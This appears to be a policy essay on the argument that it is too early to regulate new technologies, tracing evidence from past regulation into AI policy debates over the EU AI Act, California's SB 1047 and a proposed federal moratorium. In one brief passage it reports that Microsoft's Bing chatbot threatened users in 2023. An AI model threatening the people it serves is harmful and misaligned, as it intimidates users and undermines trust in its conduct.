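- **Saccharin:** in 1977 the United States required a cancer warning on the sweetener, which causes bladder cancer in rats by a mechanism that does not seem to operate in people.
- **Food irradiation:** American regulators were slow to approve the use of radiation to kill germs in food, although reviews kept finding the food safe to eat.
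- **Southern corn leaf blight:** in 1971 the US Department of Agriculture had farmers plant extra corn because it expected a crop disease to be as destructive as the year before.

About a third of the 88 cases turned out to be real risks. Acid rain, for example, did damage some high-altitude forests in the eastern United States. Scientists had not settled whether another third were real. The remaining cases included scares that no government had acted on, such as the supposed link between the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine and autism.

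Responding to a false alarm can be deadly. Doctors had vaccinated about 40 million Americans against swine flu when officials suspended the programme because of a possible link with Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease. By mid-December officials had reports of 107 cases, including six deaths, and the disease was more common among vaccinated people. One government adviser had suggested making the vaccine and storing it until there was a clearer sign of an epidemic. This was close to what Collingridge recommended, because a stockpile is easy to leave unused. But some officials feared that distributing the vaccine would take too long once people were falling ill, and the committee never properly discussed the idea.

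Hansen and Tickner conclude that fear of false alarms is misplaced. Their evidence does not fully support this, because their tests make false alarms hard to identify. Scientists can rarely show that something is harmless, and a disputed case counts as unsettled even if the evidence of harm is weak. If every unsettled case were a false alarm, the total would rise from four to about 33, more than a third of the list. Mobile phones were one of the unsettled cases in 2013, but a review commissioned by the World Health Organization has since found no link between phone use and brain cancer.

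Their definition of a false alarm also leaves out very heavy rules against small but real risks, the error that people who say it is too early to regulate usually have in mind. The European rules on modified crops might therefore not count, even if they were far too strict. Only one of the four cases, food irradiation, involved holding back a fairly new technology. Swine flu and corn blight are natural diseases, and people had been eating saccharin for decades.

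The count is more useful as a reason to be careful with lists of regulatory overreaction, since about a third of the supposed overreactions were to real dangers. One such list included nitrites, which preserve bacon but can form substances that cause cancer. American regulators decided against a ban because nitrites also prevent botulism. In 1978 they required producers to use less and to add a chemical that blocks the harmful reaction. Within a year of the start of monitoring, nearly all bacon was free of confirmable levels of the cancer-causing substances. The regulators' response looks like a sensible compromise, though a critic called the episode one of the great unfounded scares.

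### Predicted and actual costs

A second group of researchers studied what rules cost. US agencies must estimate the cost of a major rule before they issue it, so economists can later check the estimate. *On the accuracy of regulatory cost estimates* (Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson, 2000) checked the estimates for 28 rules, mostly American ones on pollution and workplace safety. Agencies had overestimated the total cost of 14 rules and underestimated only three. The other 11 estimates were either roughly accurate or impossible to classify. An earlier version of the study (Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson, 1999) counted an estimate as accurate if the actual cost was within 25% of it.

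The estimates were too high partly because companies found cheaper ways to comply. When the US government estimated the cost of giving up chlorofluorocarbons, nobody had a commercial process for making the chemical that soon replaced them in most new car air conditioners. In another case, officials limited the amount of a toxic chemical in cattle and expected farmers to have to destroy at least 17,000 animals, but farmers changed their methods and destroyed three.

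Other reasons for the overestimates are less encouraging. Steelmakers spent much less than expected on a rule about coke ovens, mainly because many of them did not fully comply. Agencies also overestimated how much pollution there was to remove, and sometimes published the highest plausible cost instead of the most likely one. Harrington and colleagues found that the two main American agencies underestimated the cost per unit of pollution removed about as often as they overestimated it.

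Later researchers repeated the exercise. In 2005, the White House Office of Management and Budget compared costs for 40 rules, some of them taken from the earlier study. In 2006, MacLeod and colleagues examined eight British rules. In *Retrospective Analysis of U.S. Federal Environmental Regulation* (2018), Morgenstern brought together new case studies and was able to compare costs for eight federal rules.

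| Study | Rules | Cost overestimated | Cost underestimated | Accurate or unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harrington and colleagues | 28 | 14 (50%) | 3 (11%) | 11 (39%) |
| Office of Management and Budget | 40 | 16 (40%) | 12 (30%) | 12 (30%) |
| MacLeod and colleagues | 8 | 5 (63%) | 2 (25%) | 1 (13%) |
| Morgenstern | 8 | 6 (75%) | 2 (25%) | 0 |

Overestimates are more common in every row, but the pattern is weaker than it looks. Five of the six overestimates in Morgenstern's review were for one programme, the energy-efficiency standards for household appliances. One of the two underestimates was for a rule requiring renewable fuel, whose cost, judged by the price of the credits that companies had to buy, was at times as much as 1,400% above the official estimate. Agencies also overestimated the benefits or effectiveness of 10 out of 18 rules.

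Simpson (2011), in *Do Regulators Overestimate the Costs of Regulation?*, argues that such counts do not prove bias. Suppose a rule is equally likely to cost 50 or 150, and an honest forecaster predicts the average, 100. The prediction is twice the real cost in the first case and two-thirds of it in the second, so the average ratio is 1.33, even though the forecaster is right on average. If a few rules turn out to be extremely expensive, an honest average will also be too high for most of the others. Simpson tested 18 rules for which he could find both predicted and actual total costs and did not detect a bias, though with so few rules he might have missed a moderate one. The predictions ranged from about a fifth of the real cost to 11 times as much, and he concludes that the estimates are bad whether or not they are biased.

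Industry's predictions have a worse record. Simpson describes a 1997 study by Hart Hodges of 12 environmental and safety rules, in which every prediction was too high and 11 were more than double the actual cost. Companies also have a reason to exaggerate costs before a rule is final. This is good reason to discount, but not ignore, a company's warning that a rule would be ruinous.

Choosing which rules to study is a problem here too. Economists can check a rule only if somebody recorded what companies spent, and they like to study rules that use markets, such as tradable pollution permits. Fraas, Kopits and Wolverton (2021), in *A Retrospective Review of Retrospective Cost Analyses*, add that the earlier reviews were small and often covered the same rules. One solution is to choose rules at random, but this has been rare. *Ex ante costs versus ex post costs of the large municipal waste combustor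 rule* examines a rule drawn by lot from 42 major ones.

Fraas and colleagues reviewed 28 studies of 13 rules from the US Environmental Protection Agency and found that, for nearly 70% of the rules, companies complied in a substantially different way than the agency had expected. This supports the complaint that regulators know too little to plan an industry's technology. It also suggests that they may not need to, if a rule sets a result and lets companies work out how to reach it.

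These comparisons count spending on equipment and operations but leave out products that nobody developed because of a rule, which is the damage that matters most to the claim that it is too early to regulate. Economists have no good way to measure that loss for a single regulation. Most of the rules also applied to established industries such as power generation and paper, whose basic technology was unlikely to disappear because of a badly timed rule.

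### The Red Flag Act, mobile phones and European apps

Critics of early regulation often cite Britain's Locomotive Act of 1865, better known as the Red Flag Act. It limited self-propelled road vehicles to four miles an hour in the country and two in towns. It required a crew of three, one of whom had to walk at least 60 yards ahead with a red flag. Parliament relaxed the flag requirement in 1878, and in 1896 it exempted light vehicles from most of the restrictions and let them go up to 14 miles an hour.

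Whether the act came too early depends on the vehicle. Parliament had in mind heavy steam engines that frightened horses and damaged roads, and steam carriages had been carrying passengers since the 1830s. But the act is now famous for obstructing the petrol car, which Karl Benz did not patent until 1886, 21 years after the act passed. Parliament had covered light cars by accident, much as European legislators later covered gene-edited plants.

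French and German carmakers had a clear lead by the 1890s, and the act probably contributed. Nobody has measured by how much, and Britain's excellent railways also reduced the need for road vehicles. The act burdened petrol cars for about ten years. By the 1930s Britain was the largest car producer in Europe, so the damage does not seem to have lasted.

The best-known estimate of the cost of delaying a new technology is for mobile phones. In *Valuing the Effect of Regulation on New Services in Telecommunications*, the economist Jerry Hausman (1997) used prices and subscriber numbers in large American cities to estimate how much more customers would have been willing to pay than they did. He put this benefit at up to about $50 billion a year by the mid-1990s. The Federal Communications Commission began considering in 1968 whether to assign radio frequencies to mobile phones, but the first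 commercial American network didn't open until 1983, though Japan had one in 1979.

The delay certainly cost a lot, but multiplying $50 billion by the number of lost years would exaggerate the amount. The first handheld phone sold for the American network cost nearly $4,000, and a phone in 1975 would have been worse and probably more expensive. Far fewer people would have bought one than in 1994.

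The commission spent years deciding which frequencies to release and who should have them. Companies could not start without its permission, so its deliberation held up the technology. This was also not a case of an early rule, and the commission had not decided that mobile phones were dangerous. Hausman's estimate is therefore a good argument against slow licensing, but it gives little reason to oppose rules for companies that are already free to operate.

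Europe's General Data Protection Regulation, which took effect in May 2018, has provided much better data. Rebecca Janßen and colleagues followed 4.1 million apps on Google's app store from 2016 to 2019 in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022). About a third of the available apps disappeared after the law took effect, and the number of new ones fell by half. Many of the lost apps had few users. But developers can't tell in advance which apps will succeed, so fewer new apps probably means fewer good ones. Using an economic model, the researchers estimated that the benefit to consumers would fall by about a third in the long run.

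The figures are striking, but the study had no similar group of unaffected apps for comparison, because app stores sell worldwide and the law took effect across the EU on one day. Google was also changing its own requirements for developers during those years.

*The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment*, first issued in 2018 by Jian Jia, Ginger Zhe Jin and Liad Wagman, compared investment in young European technology companies with investment in American ones, before and after the law took effect. Relative to the United States, the number of weekly deals in Europe fell by 17.6% and the average amount per deal fell by 39.6%. The 2018 version covered only the first few months under the law, when investors may have been waiting to see how strictly regulators would enforce it.

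Some effects did fade. Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg studied the outside companies that provide services to websites, such as advertising and visitor statistics. In the week after the law took effect, websites cut their use of these suppliers for European visitors by 15%, and the market became 17% more concentrated, with Google and Facebook gaining share. Both changes had largely disappeared by the end of 2018, although the effect on advertising companies lasted longer.

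Together, these studies are the best evidence that a heavy rule can hurt small firms and help large ones. None of them estimates the value of the privacy Europeans gained, so we can't judge from them whether the law was a mistake. The law also came late. The EU had regulated personal data since 1995, and by 2018 smartphone apps had been on sale for a decade.

### Dickinson's case against special statutes

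Dickinson thinks courts should govern new technologies mainly through general law. He argues more from how institutions work than from counts of cases. He says legislators cannot collect the scattered practical knowledge that a good technical rule requires, so they turn for help to the largest companies, which favour rules that they can afford and smaller rivals cannot. In his account, officials then apply the rules with their own careers in mind. A drug regulator, for example, gets blamed for approving a harmful drug but rarely for delaying a good one, because patients who never received it are hard to count.

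His main example of a statute that aged badly is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986. Congress wrote it to stop hackers from breaking into sensitive computers, such as the federal government's, and in 1996 extended it to almost any computer connected to the internet. The law punished people who "exceed authorized access". As office computers became common, prosecutors and employers could argue that an employee who broke company policy by checking her personal email at work had committed a federal crime.

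Courts disagreed about this for years. In 2021 the Supreme Court ruled on the case of a police officer who had looked up a licence plate for private reasons in a database he was allowed to use. It decided, by 6 votes to 3, that people exceed their access only when they obtain information that is off limits to them, not when they misuse information they are allowed to see.

The case does show that a statute can last for decades after its assumptions have failed. But the worst problem came from the 1996 amendment, when Congress extended a narrow offence to nearly everyone. The disputed phrase was also broad and flexible, like the general standards that Dickinson prefers to detailed rules. The courts took 35 years to settle what it meant, which counts against relying on them to interpret such standards.

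General law can also fail to cover a new kind of wrong. In the 1980s two British hackers got into Prestel, an early online service, and prosecutors charged them under a law against forgery. The House of Lords ruled in 1988 that this was not forgery, and Parliament passed a special law on computer misuse two years later.

Asbestos is a harder case for his view. Ordinary injury law existed throughout the twentieth century, but American workers didn't begin to win large numbers of claims against the manufacturers until the 1970s, decades after many of them had breathed in the dust. Courts usually act after someone can prove an injury, which works well for car crashes but badly for a disease that takes 30 years to appear.

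The cost comparisons show, as he argues, that regulators are poor at predicting how an industry will respond. They give less support to the idea that such mistakes usually do serious harm, because companies often found a cheaper way to comply. The European privacy studies support his warning about small firms. His historical examples, which include comic books and video games, are scares that now look foolish. Choosing cases with hindsight is also a weakness of the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons* volumes, which collect warnings that now look wise.

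In *How Not to Embarrass the Future*, Dickinson and Frazier (2025) recommend that legislators who insist on a statute include a sunset clause, a required review of whether the rule worked, and a "sunrise clause", which delays the rule until the agency can enforce it. They doubt that politicians will do this, because voters reward visible action. A sunset clause reduces the risk that a bad rule will last, but a sunrise clause could repeat the trouble with private spaceflight if legislators do not define when the agency counts as ready.

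### Early rules and late ones

Almost none of these researchers recorded how old a technology was when it was regulated. They can show that a rule was costly or a warning was sound, but not whether the same rule would have worked better ten years earlier or later. To find that out, researchers would have to follow similar technologies in places that regulated them at different times, including technologies that never caused trouble.

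The app study measures the disruption from regulating an established market, which is partly due to regulating late. Some of the apps that disappeared in 2018 had been built around collecting personal data, and their developers had to redesign them or give up. If the same requirements had applied when app stores opened in 2008, developers could have planned for them from the start and avoided rebuilding their apps. But some developers might never have started, and nobody would have noticed the missing apps.

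Harrington and colleagues point out, in favour of waiting, that companies may use a delay to find cheaper methods. This could explain why, when an industry protests and wins a delay, the rule often costs less than the industry predicted. People conclude that the industry exaggerated, but an immediate rule might have cost about as much as it said. While American officials spent two years preparing the rule on chlorofluorocarbons, companies worked hard on alternatives. More time does not always lower costs, though. A vehicle inspection programme started long after its original deadline and still cost much more than the agency had estimated.

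The companies looking for alternatives to chlorofluorocarbons knew that a rule was coming. American websites posted privacy notices while the Federal Trade Commission was threatening to ask for a law. Companies have a reason to prepare during a delay if they know a rule is coming, but much less reason if the government has promised not to regulate.

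## The claim applied to AI, 2016 to early 2025

American officials were saying it was too early for general rules on AI years before ChatGPT was released. In October 2016 the Obama administration's National Science and Technology Council reported that most people it had consulted thought broad regulation of AI research or practice would be inadvisable "at this time". It expected the agencies that already regulated cars and aircraft to adapt their rules. This was reasonable, because most AI systems then did a single job, such as steering a car, and an existing agency often regulated that job.

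In November 2020 the Trump administration's Office of Management and Budget told agencies not to hold AI to an impossibly high standard, and to consider pilot programmes and voluntary standards before writing rules. Neither administration explained how anyone would know when it was no longer too early to regulate AI. The 2016 reasoning also weakened as companies built general-purpose models. One model can write software, give medical advice and answer questions about chemistry, and no single agency covers all of that.

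### Altman asks for a licence and Gil says it is too early

In May 2023, six months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked Congress to regulate AI (Fortune, 2024). He proposed an agency that would license the most capable models and revoke the licences of companies that broke safety standards. He also said the rules should not burden small companies, but sceptics suspected that licensing would mainly protect OpenAI from competitors.

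Elad Gil, an investor in AI start-ups, was one of the sceptics. In *AI Regulation*, an essay from about September 2023, he answered the calls for regulation with "It is too early to do so." He argued that AI had not made misinformation or cyberattacks noticeably more common, that chemical attacks using AI were purely theoretical, and that existing laws already covered many of the harms people feared. He expected regulation to protect the largest companies and send research abroad.

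Gil's main cautionary example was nuclear power. He wrote that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission had approved no new reactor design since the 1970s. This is wrong. The commission had certified several, and a reactor using one of them had begun commercial operation in Georgia that summer. But that reactor was years late and far over budget, and Gil's broader point that America had almost stopped building reactors is fair.

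He allowed two main exceptions. The government should keep its export controls on advanced chip technology, and it could require companies to report certain harms and near misses, often confidentially. He also said he would regulate once AI posed "actual existential risk", which he expected to take decades. He did not say how anyone would recognise that moment, and such a danger might leave little time to pass a law after people agreed it was real. Incident reports would help because they could reveal dangerous failures before a disaster.

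### Foundation models in the EU AI Act

The European Commission proposed its AI Act in April 2021, with rules that depended mainly on how people used a system. Using AI to screen job applicants, for example, would bring strict duties. The draft barely addressed foundation models, which developers train on broad data so that others can adapt them to many tasks. After ChatGPT became popular, the European Parliament voted in June 2023 to add duties for companies that build foundation models.

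More than 150 executives from firms including Siemens, Renault and Airbus signed an open letter that June warning that the draft would damage Europe's competitiveness. Time reported that OpenAI had privately told EU officials in 2022 that its GPT-3 model was not in itself a high-risk system.

In November 2023 the French, German and Italian governments proposed "mandatory self-regulation" for foundation models, through codes of conduct that would carry no penalties at first. They opposed what they called "un-tested norms", a version of the too-early claim, and wanted the law to regulate uses of AI rather than the models themselves. France and Germany also had young companies to protect. The French start-up Mistral was seven months old, and Cédric O, a former French digital minister, was one of its advisers and shareholders.

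The three governments got part of what they wanted. Under the deal reached that December, developers of general-purpose models must document them and respect copyright, with lighter duties for many open models. If a company trains a model with more than 10^25 computing operations, the law presumes that the model poses a systemic risk. The developer must then test it, reduce the risks, secure it and report serious incidents. These duties began in August 2025.

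In February 2024 Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft, which annoyed some members of the European Parliament who had heard that lighter rules would help Europe compete with large American companies. The partnership does not make Mistral's earlier argument wrong, since a small company needs an outside supplier of computing power.

Europe's experience gives some support to the claim that it was too early to regulate AI. If the EU had passed the Commission's draft quickly, the law would have largely missed the technology that soon mattered most. But Parliament could add the missing duties while the bill was still under negotiation, so the EU did not have to stop legislating to fix this.

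### What SB 1047 required

In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, known as SB 1047. AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024) reproduces the final text. The bill applied to models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million of computing to train, and to expensive modified versions of them.

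It was meant to prevent "critical harm". This included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon that a model had helped someone create or use. It also included mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, or from serious crimes by a model acting with little human oversight. Developers had three sets of duties:

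- **Before training:** protect the model against theft and misuse, be able to shut it down, and publish a safety plan.
- **Before release:** test whether the model could cause or materially enable critical harm, and hold it back if the risk was unreasonable.
- **Afterwards:** hire an outside auditor every year from 2026, and report safety incidents to the state attorney general within 72 hours.

The bill also protected whistleblowers and required large cloud providers to identify customers who bought enough computing power to train such a model. If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the attorney general could seek a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, or up to 30% for a repeat violation. For a model just over the threshold, those limits were about $10 million and $30 million. From 2027 a state agency would update the computing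 threshold every year. Unlike Altman's proposal, the bill did not require developers to get a licence.

The state senate approved the bill 32 to 1 in May, according to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024). In August Wiener removed a proposed regulatory division and the threat of perjury charges over safety statements. The legislature passed the amended bill at the end of the month.

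### Objections about timing and about design

The objections differ in whether waiting could have answered them. Zoe Lofgren, a Silicon Valley congresswoman and the senior Democrat on the House science committee, made the clearest argument about timing. In a letter to Wiener published by the House Science Committee Democrats (2024), she wrote that the science of AI safety was "still in its infancy". Developers had no standardised tests for whether a model could cause critical harm, and the federal guidance mentioned in the bill did not exist yet. Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California's AI bill* (2024) reported that eight California Democrats in Congress, including Lofgren, made a similar argument to Governor Gavin Newsom.

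Companies agreed with much of this. A Meta executive complained of "a mandate to meet standards that don't exist", according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024) said auditors would have no standard measures of safety to apply, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) called the requirements "premature". NetChoice (2024) called the harms "entirely theoretical" in a joint letter with seven other groups.

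The lack of standards was a problem, but it would not have made compliance impossible. Under the final text, developers could design their own tests and only had to consider outside guidance. They would still have faced uncertainty, because a company might have learned only from a court, years later, whether it had taken "reasonable care". Cryptocurrency companies made much the same complaint about the Securities and Exchange Commission.

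The main objection to the bill's design concerned open models, and waiting would not have answered it. A developer that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, cannot recall them or control what people do with them. Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face (2024), which support open development, told Wiener they shared his goals but feared the bill would harm open source. In a letter published by the technology trade group CCIA (2024), a business coalition said that holding developers liable for what others built would stop them from releasing large open models. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) noted that Wiener had responded by limiting key requirements to models the developer still controlled, but developers could be liable for some modified copies.

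Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, also opposed the bill, arguing in Fortune that it would hurt American innovation (Li, 2024). Ion Stoica, a Berkeley professor and co-founder of the AI company Databricks, predicted that if the bill passed, foreign open models, probably Chinese ones, would overtake American ones within a year. The bill failed, and in January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, the strongest open model at the time. Chinese developers had caught up without the bill, though Stoica may still have been right about its effect.

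Andreessen Horowitz also criticised the thresholds, comparing them to 1990s export controls on "supercomputers" less powerful than a modern smartphone, and warned that the bill would soon cover many start-ups. But the bill covered a newly trained model only if it exceeded both the computing threshold and the cost threshold. As computing gets cheaper, the same training costs less, so the bill was at least as likely to miss dangerous models that were cheap to train as to cover many start-ups.

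Another objection was about who should regulate. OpenAI (2024) said it supported the bill's aim but thought weapons and national security should be left to the federal government. It named three federal bills it had endorsed. One would have given the US AI Safety Institute backing from Congress, another would have expanded researchers' access to computing, and the third was about education. None would have required companies to test models for dangerous abilities. Wiener told start-up founders that he had no confidence the federal government would act.

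### Supporters and the veto

The bill's best-known supporters were Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Turing Award with LeCun for their work on neural networks. They wrote to Newsom with the law professor Lawrence Lessig and the computer scientist Stuart Russell, calling the bill "the bare minimum for effective regulation" (*Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell*, 2024). The four pointed out that large developers had already promised many of the same steps, and predicted that rejecting the bill would look even more mistaken within a year, when more capable models came out.

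Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, told the news organisation CalMatters that the bill would have prevented or quickly exposed a breach of safety procedures he said he had seen in 2022. Elon Musk, who owned the AI company xAI, also supported the bill.

The AI company Anthropic (2024) was more hesitant. It had asked for many amendments and got some of them, and in August it told Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs". Its letter is unusually useful because it gives timeframes. Anthropic thought serious misuse of AI in biology or cyberattacks might be possible in one to three years, and that detailed rules might make sense in as little as two to three. It agreed that safety research was immature, and thought regulation should therefore not prescribe methods but should push companies to develop better ones.

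Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, objecting to both its timing and its design. In his veto message, Newsom (2024) described AI as "a technology still in its infancy" and wanted rules based on an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems and their capabilities. He also objected that the bill covered models according to their size and cost, so it could miss a small but dangerous model while imposing strict standards on a large one doing harmless work.

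Both design objections have some merit, but it would be hard to address both in one law. A law that ignored size would apply to many more developers, including the small ones the critics wanted to protect. A law that covered only high-risk uses might miss the danger that worried Wiener, because someone using a general chatbot to plan an attack would not register it as a high-risk use.

Newsom explicitly rejected waiting for "a major catastrophe". He had also just signed more than a dozen bills on specific AI risks, so his veto was not a general refusal to regulate. Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024) reported that he asked Li and other experts to help develop new guardrails. Fortune (2024) noted that Li had vocally opposed the bill and that her start-up, World Labs, had raised $230 million.

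### How much evidence a law needs

Five days before the veto, 17 researchers, including Li and Stoica, published a short statement, *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (Bommasani, Arora and colleagues, 2024). They said that "highly committal policy" should meet a high standard of evidence. They wanted researchers to measure marginal risk, the danger that AI adds to what people can already do with tools such as search engines.

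Transformer, a publication on AI policy, reported a sudden increase in calls for "evidence-based policy" around this time, and said many of the people making them doubted that AI could cause a catastrophe. But Bommasani and colleagues wanted governments to do more than wait. They supported mandatory transparency for advanced models, reports of harmful incidents and an early-warning system. They also wanted a blueprint that would match possible developments, such as a dangerous new capability, to a policy response, whereas Congress never set such conditions for private spaceflight.

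The weak point of their proposal is that they did not define "highly committal". SB 1047 contained both a kind of rule that presumably is highly committal, a ban on releasing a model, and a kind that presumably is not, a duty to report accidents.

In February 2025 three researchers in AI and its governance published a detailed reply, *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025). It argued that the existing evidence is skewed, so a government that relies on it will neglect some dangers. Technology companies do or pay for much of the research, and they choose what to disclose. When Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened users in February 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on what had gone wrong. Some effects are hard to measure in a laboratory. Others have no precedent, and a good record can be misleading, as it was for the space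 shuttle Challenger, which flew nine successful missions before it broke up.

Their central distinction is between substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with an AI system, and process rules, which govern how they do it. In food law, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule, and a requirement to print a nutrition label is a process rule. They accept that uncertainty can be a good reason to postpone substantive rules, but consider it a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because process rules produce the missing information.

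They list 15 objectives for such rules. The table below compares these objectives with the final text of SB 1047 and with their own assessment of EU law in February 2025.

| Objective | SB 1047 | EU law |
|---|---|---|
| A government institute that studies AI risks | Partly | Yes |
| Registration of frontier models | Partly | Yes |
| Basic facts about each model and its intended uses | No | Yes |
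| Risk assessments by the developer | Yes | Yes |
| Risk assessments by outsiders | Partly | Partly |
| Plans to reduce risks to society | Yes | Yes |
| Reports on use and effects after release | Partly | Yes |
| Documented security measures | Yes | Yes |
| Records of computing power | Partly | Partly |
| Documented shutdown procedures | Yes | Partly |
| Documents open to regulators and, with redactions, the public | Yes | Partly |
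| Courts may compare a developer's documents with its rivals' | Yes | No |
| Labels on AI-generated content | No | Partly |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Yes | Yes |
| Incident reports | Yes | Yes |

SB 1047 would have fully met eight of the objectives and partly met five. By the same researchers' count, the United States as a whole had met only one, with its AI Safety Institute. Some of the bill's opponents liked these parts. In a letter written after the August amendments, Lofgren and her colleague Anna Eshoo (2024) welcomed public reporting and whistleblower protection but objected to the bill's main restrictions, including the duty to hold back a dangerous model. A law containing only the process rules would have avoided much of the argument about evidence.

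The history of private spaceflight supports requiring disclosure early, because companies kept their safety data to themselves while Congress waited for the industry to mature. But Casper and colleagues may underestimate the burden of process rules. They call the risk of unnecessary paperwork practically negligible, which is plausible for a company that spends $100 million to train a model but not for a small one. Letting courts compare companies' documents could also turn a reporting duty into a source of liability, and companies might then write their reports mainly to protect themselves.

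By July 2025 the two sides were closer. Bommasani and all 16 of his original co-authors had joined in recommending that governments require major AI companies to disclose more about their safety practices. They also acknowledged that industries had sometimes used demands for evidence to justify inaction.

### The tobacco comparison

Casper and colleagues quote three similar calls for more evidence, from a doctor testifying about tobacco in 1965, a scientist opposing action on climate change in 1990, and Lofgren and other members of Congress writing about SB 1047. Casper and colleagues also point out that five of the 17 researchers behind the 2024 statement had ties to companies that the statement did not disclose. One was a vice-president of AI research at Meta, and others had co-founded AI companies.

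The researchers should have disclosed those ties. But the comparison with tobacco does not show that the sceptics were wrong about AI or acting in bad faith. In 1964, a year before that testimony, the US Surgeon General had reviewed thousands of studies and concluded that smoking caused lung cancer in men. Smoking was already killing people, whereas in 2024 nobody had used an AI model to cause mass casualties, and leading scientists disagreed about whether anyone soon could.

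Tobacco companies publicly denied a danger that their own scientists recognised, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic publicly warned that their models might help people make weapons. Supporters of SB 1047 had interests as well. Dan Hendrycks, whose Center for AI Safety backed the bill, was an adviser to xAI, according to Fortune.

People who turned out to be right have also said similar things, including Paul Berg when he opposed a rush to legislate on recombinant DNA. The tobacco case is more useful as a warning that companies can hold evidence the public lacks. Cigarette companies hid damaging research for decades, and AI developers likewise know things about their models that outsiders cannot check.

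### The evidence dilemma

In January 2025, the *International AI Safety Report*, a review by 96 experts that Bengio chaired, called this problem an "evidence dilemma" for policymakers. AI can improve suddenly, before scientists understand the new risks. Early measures may prove unnecessary or ineffective, but waiting for stronger evidence may leave society unprepared. Legislative staff at the California State Assembly quoted the passage later that year when they analysed a successor to SB 1047.

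This is close to the Collingridge dilemma, but Collingridge worried mostly that a technology would become entrenched, while the experts worried more about speed. Even a government that can still regulate may have too little time to act between the first convincing evidence and the harm.

The second edition, published in February 2026, described the same dilemma and explained why evidence arrives so slowly. Pre-release tests often fail to predict how a model will behave in real use, and companies keep much of the relevant information private. More time would help with the first problem if researchers used it to develop better tests, but it would do little about the second unless companies chose or were required to share what they knew.

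### What opponents said was missing in 2024

Some objections to SB 1047 implied that a similar law might become reasonable later. The table restates these objections as conditions that later events could meet. The critics named what was missing, but the tests in the last column are interpretations of what they asked for.

| Missing in 2024 | Who said so | What would supply it |
|---|---|---|
| Standard tests for critical harm | Lofgren, Andreessen Horowitz | A government or standards body publishes tests that several leading developers use |
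| Federal safety guidance | Lofgren | The National Institute of Standards and Technology issues final guidance on severe misuse; it had published a first draft in July 2024 |
| Agreed definitions and categories of risk | Lofgren and Eshoo | Regulators and leading developers adopt a common set |
| Scientific evidence of mass-casualty risk | Lofgren | Controlled studies find that a model gives people substantial help with a weapon or a major cyberattack, beyond what they get from existing tools |
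| A real case of mass casualties | NetChoice | Investigators trace such an event to the misuse of a model |
| An analysis of where AI capabilities are heading | Newsom | Experts publish one based on measurements of frontier models |
| Federal regulation | OpenAI | Congress passes binding safety duties for frontier developers |

When Newsom vetoed the bill, Lofgren also said that Congress and the administration were "both moving on AI governance", according to the House Science Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom for Veto of Over-Restrictive California AI Bill* (2024).

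NetChoice and its allies wanted any law against catastrophic misuse to wait for a real example, which nobody should want to see. Such a law could not prevent the first catastrophe. Laboratory studies could provide the scientific evidence Lofgren asked for without anyone being hurt, though scientists may still disagree about how well their results predict what a real attacker could do.

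## AI policy in 2025 and 2026: delays, reversals and voluntary commitments

Newsom's veto of SB 1047 left California free to try again. In the spring of 2025, Republicans in Congress tried to impose a ten-year ban on states enforcing AI laws.

### The proposed moratorium on state laws

The ban was part of a large tax and budget bill. The original text would have barred states for a decade from enforcing "any law or regulation regulating artificial intelligence models", AI systems or automated decision systems. It included no federal rules to replace the state ones. The House passed the bill by 215 votes to 214 on 22 May, after exempting state laws that impose criminal penalties, according to IAPP's *Proposed moratorium on state level AI regulation heads to US Senate*.

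Supporters of a ban used private spaceflight as a model. In April 2025, Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours limited government, had suggested a "learning period moratorium" to a House working group in *How a Learning Period Moratorium Can Address Premature Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (Thierer, 2025). He argued that a pause would protect small companies and open-source developers, and give officials time to learn which problems needed new rules. His precedents were the Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998, which Congress later made permanent, and the spaceflight law of 2004, whose ban Congress has repeatedly extended. Thierer did not say what evidence would show that an AI learning period should end.

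His proposal was milder than the House's in one way. It would have limited new federal and state AI rules, whereas the House wanted to suspend existing state laws.

Most supporters of the moratorium worried less about AI's immaturity than about having to follow 50 sets of state rules. Thierer counted more than 900 AI bills in the first three months of 2025, compared with 743 in all of 2024. The Senate Commerce Committee's collection of endorsements, *Conservatives, Little Tech, and Business Leaders Voice Support*, also mentions competition with China and the cost to start-ups. Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute came closest to arguing that it was too early to regulate when he praised the moratorium for "getting regulation right over getting it fast". The National Retail Federation wrote that there was "much to learn from the states already regulating AI", but it wanted to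 stop those states from enforcing their laws, which would have removed most of the opportunity to learn from them.

Ted Cruz, the Republican chairman of the Senate Commerce Committee, hoped to repeat the light-touch internet policy of the 1990s, according to IAPP's *US Senate hearing gives a preview of AI on Cruz control*. Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill* (2025) reported that the moratorium was also the top priority for Microsoft, Meta and other large technology companies.

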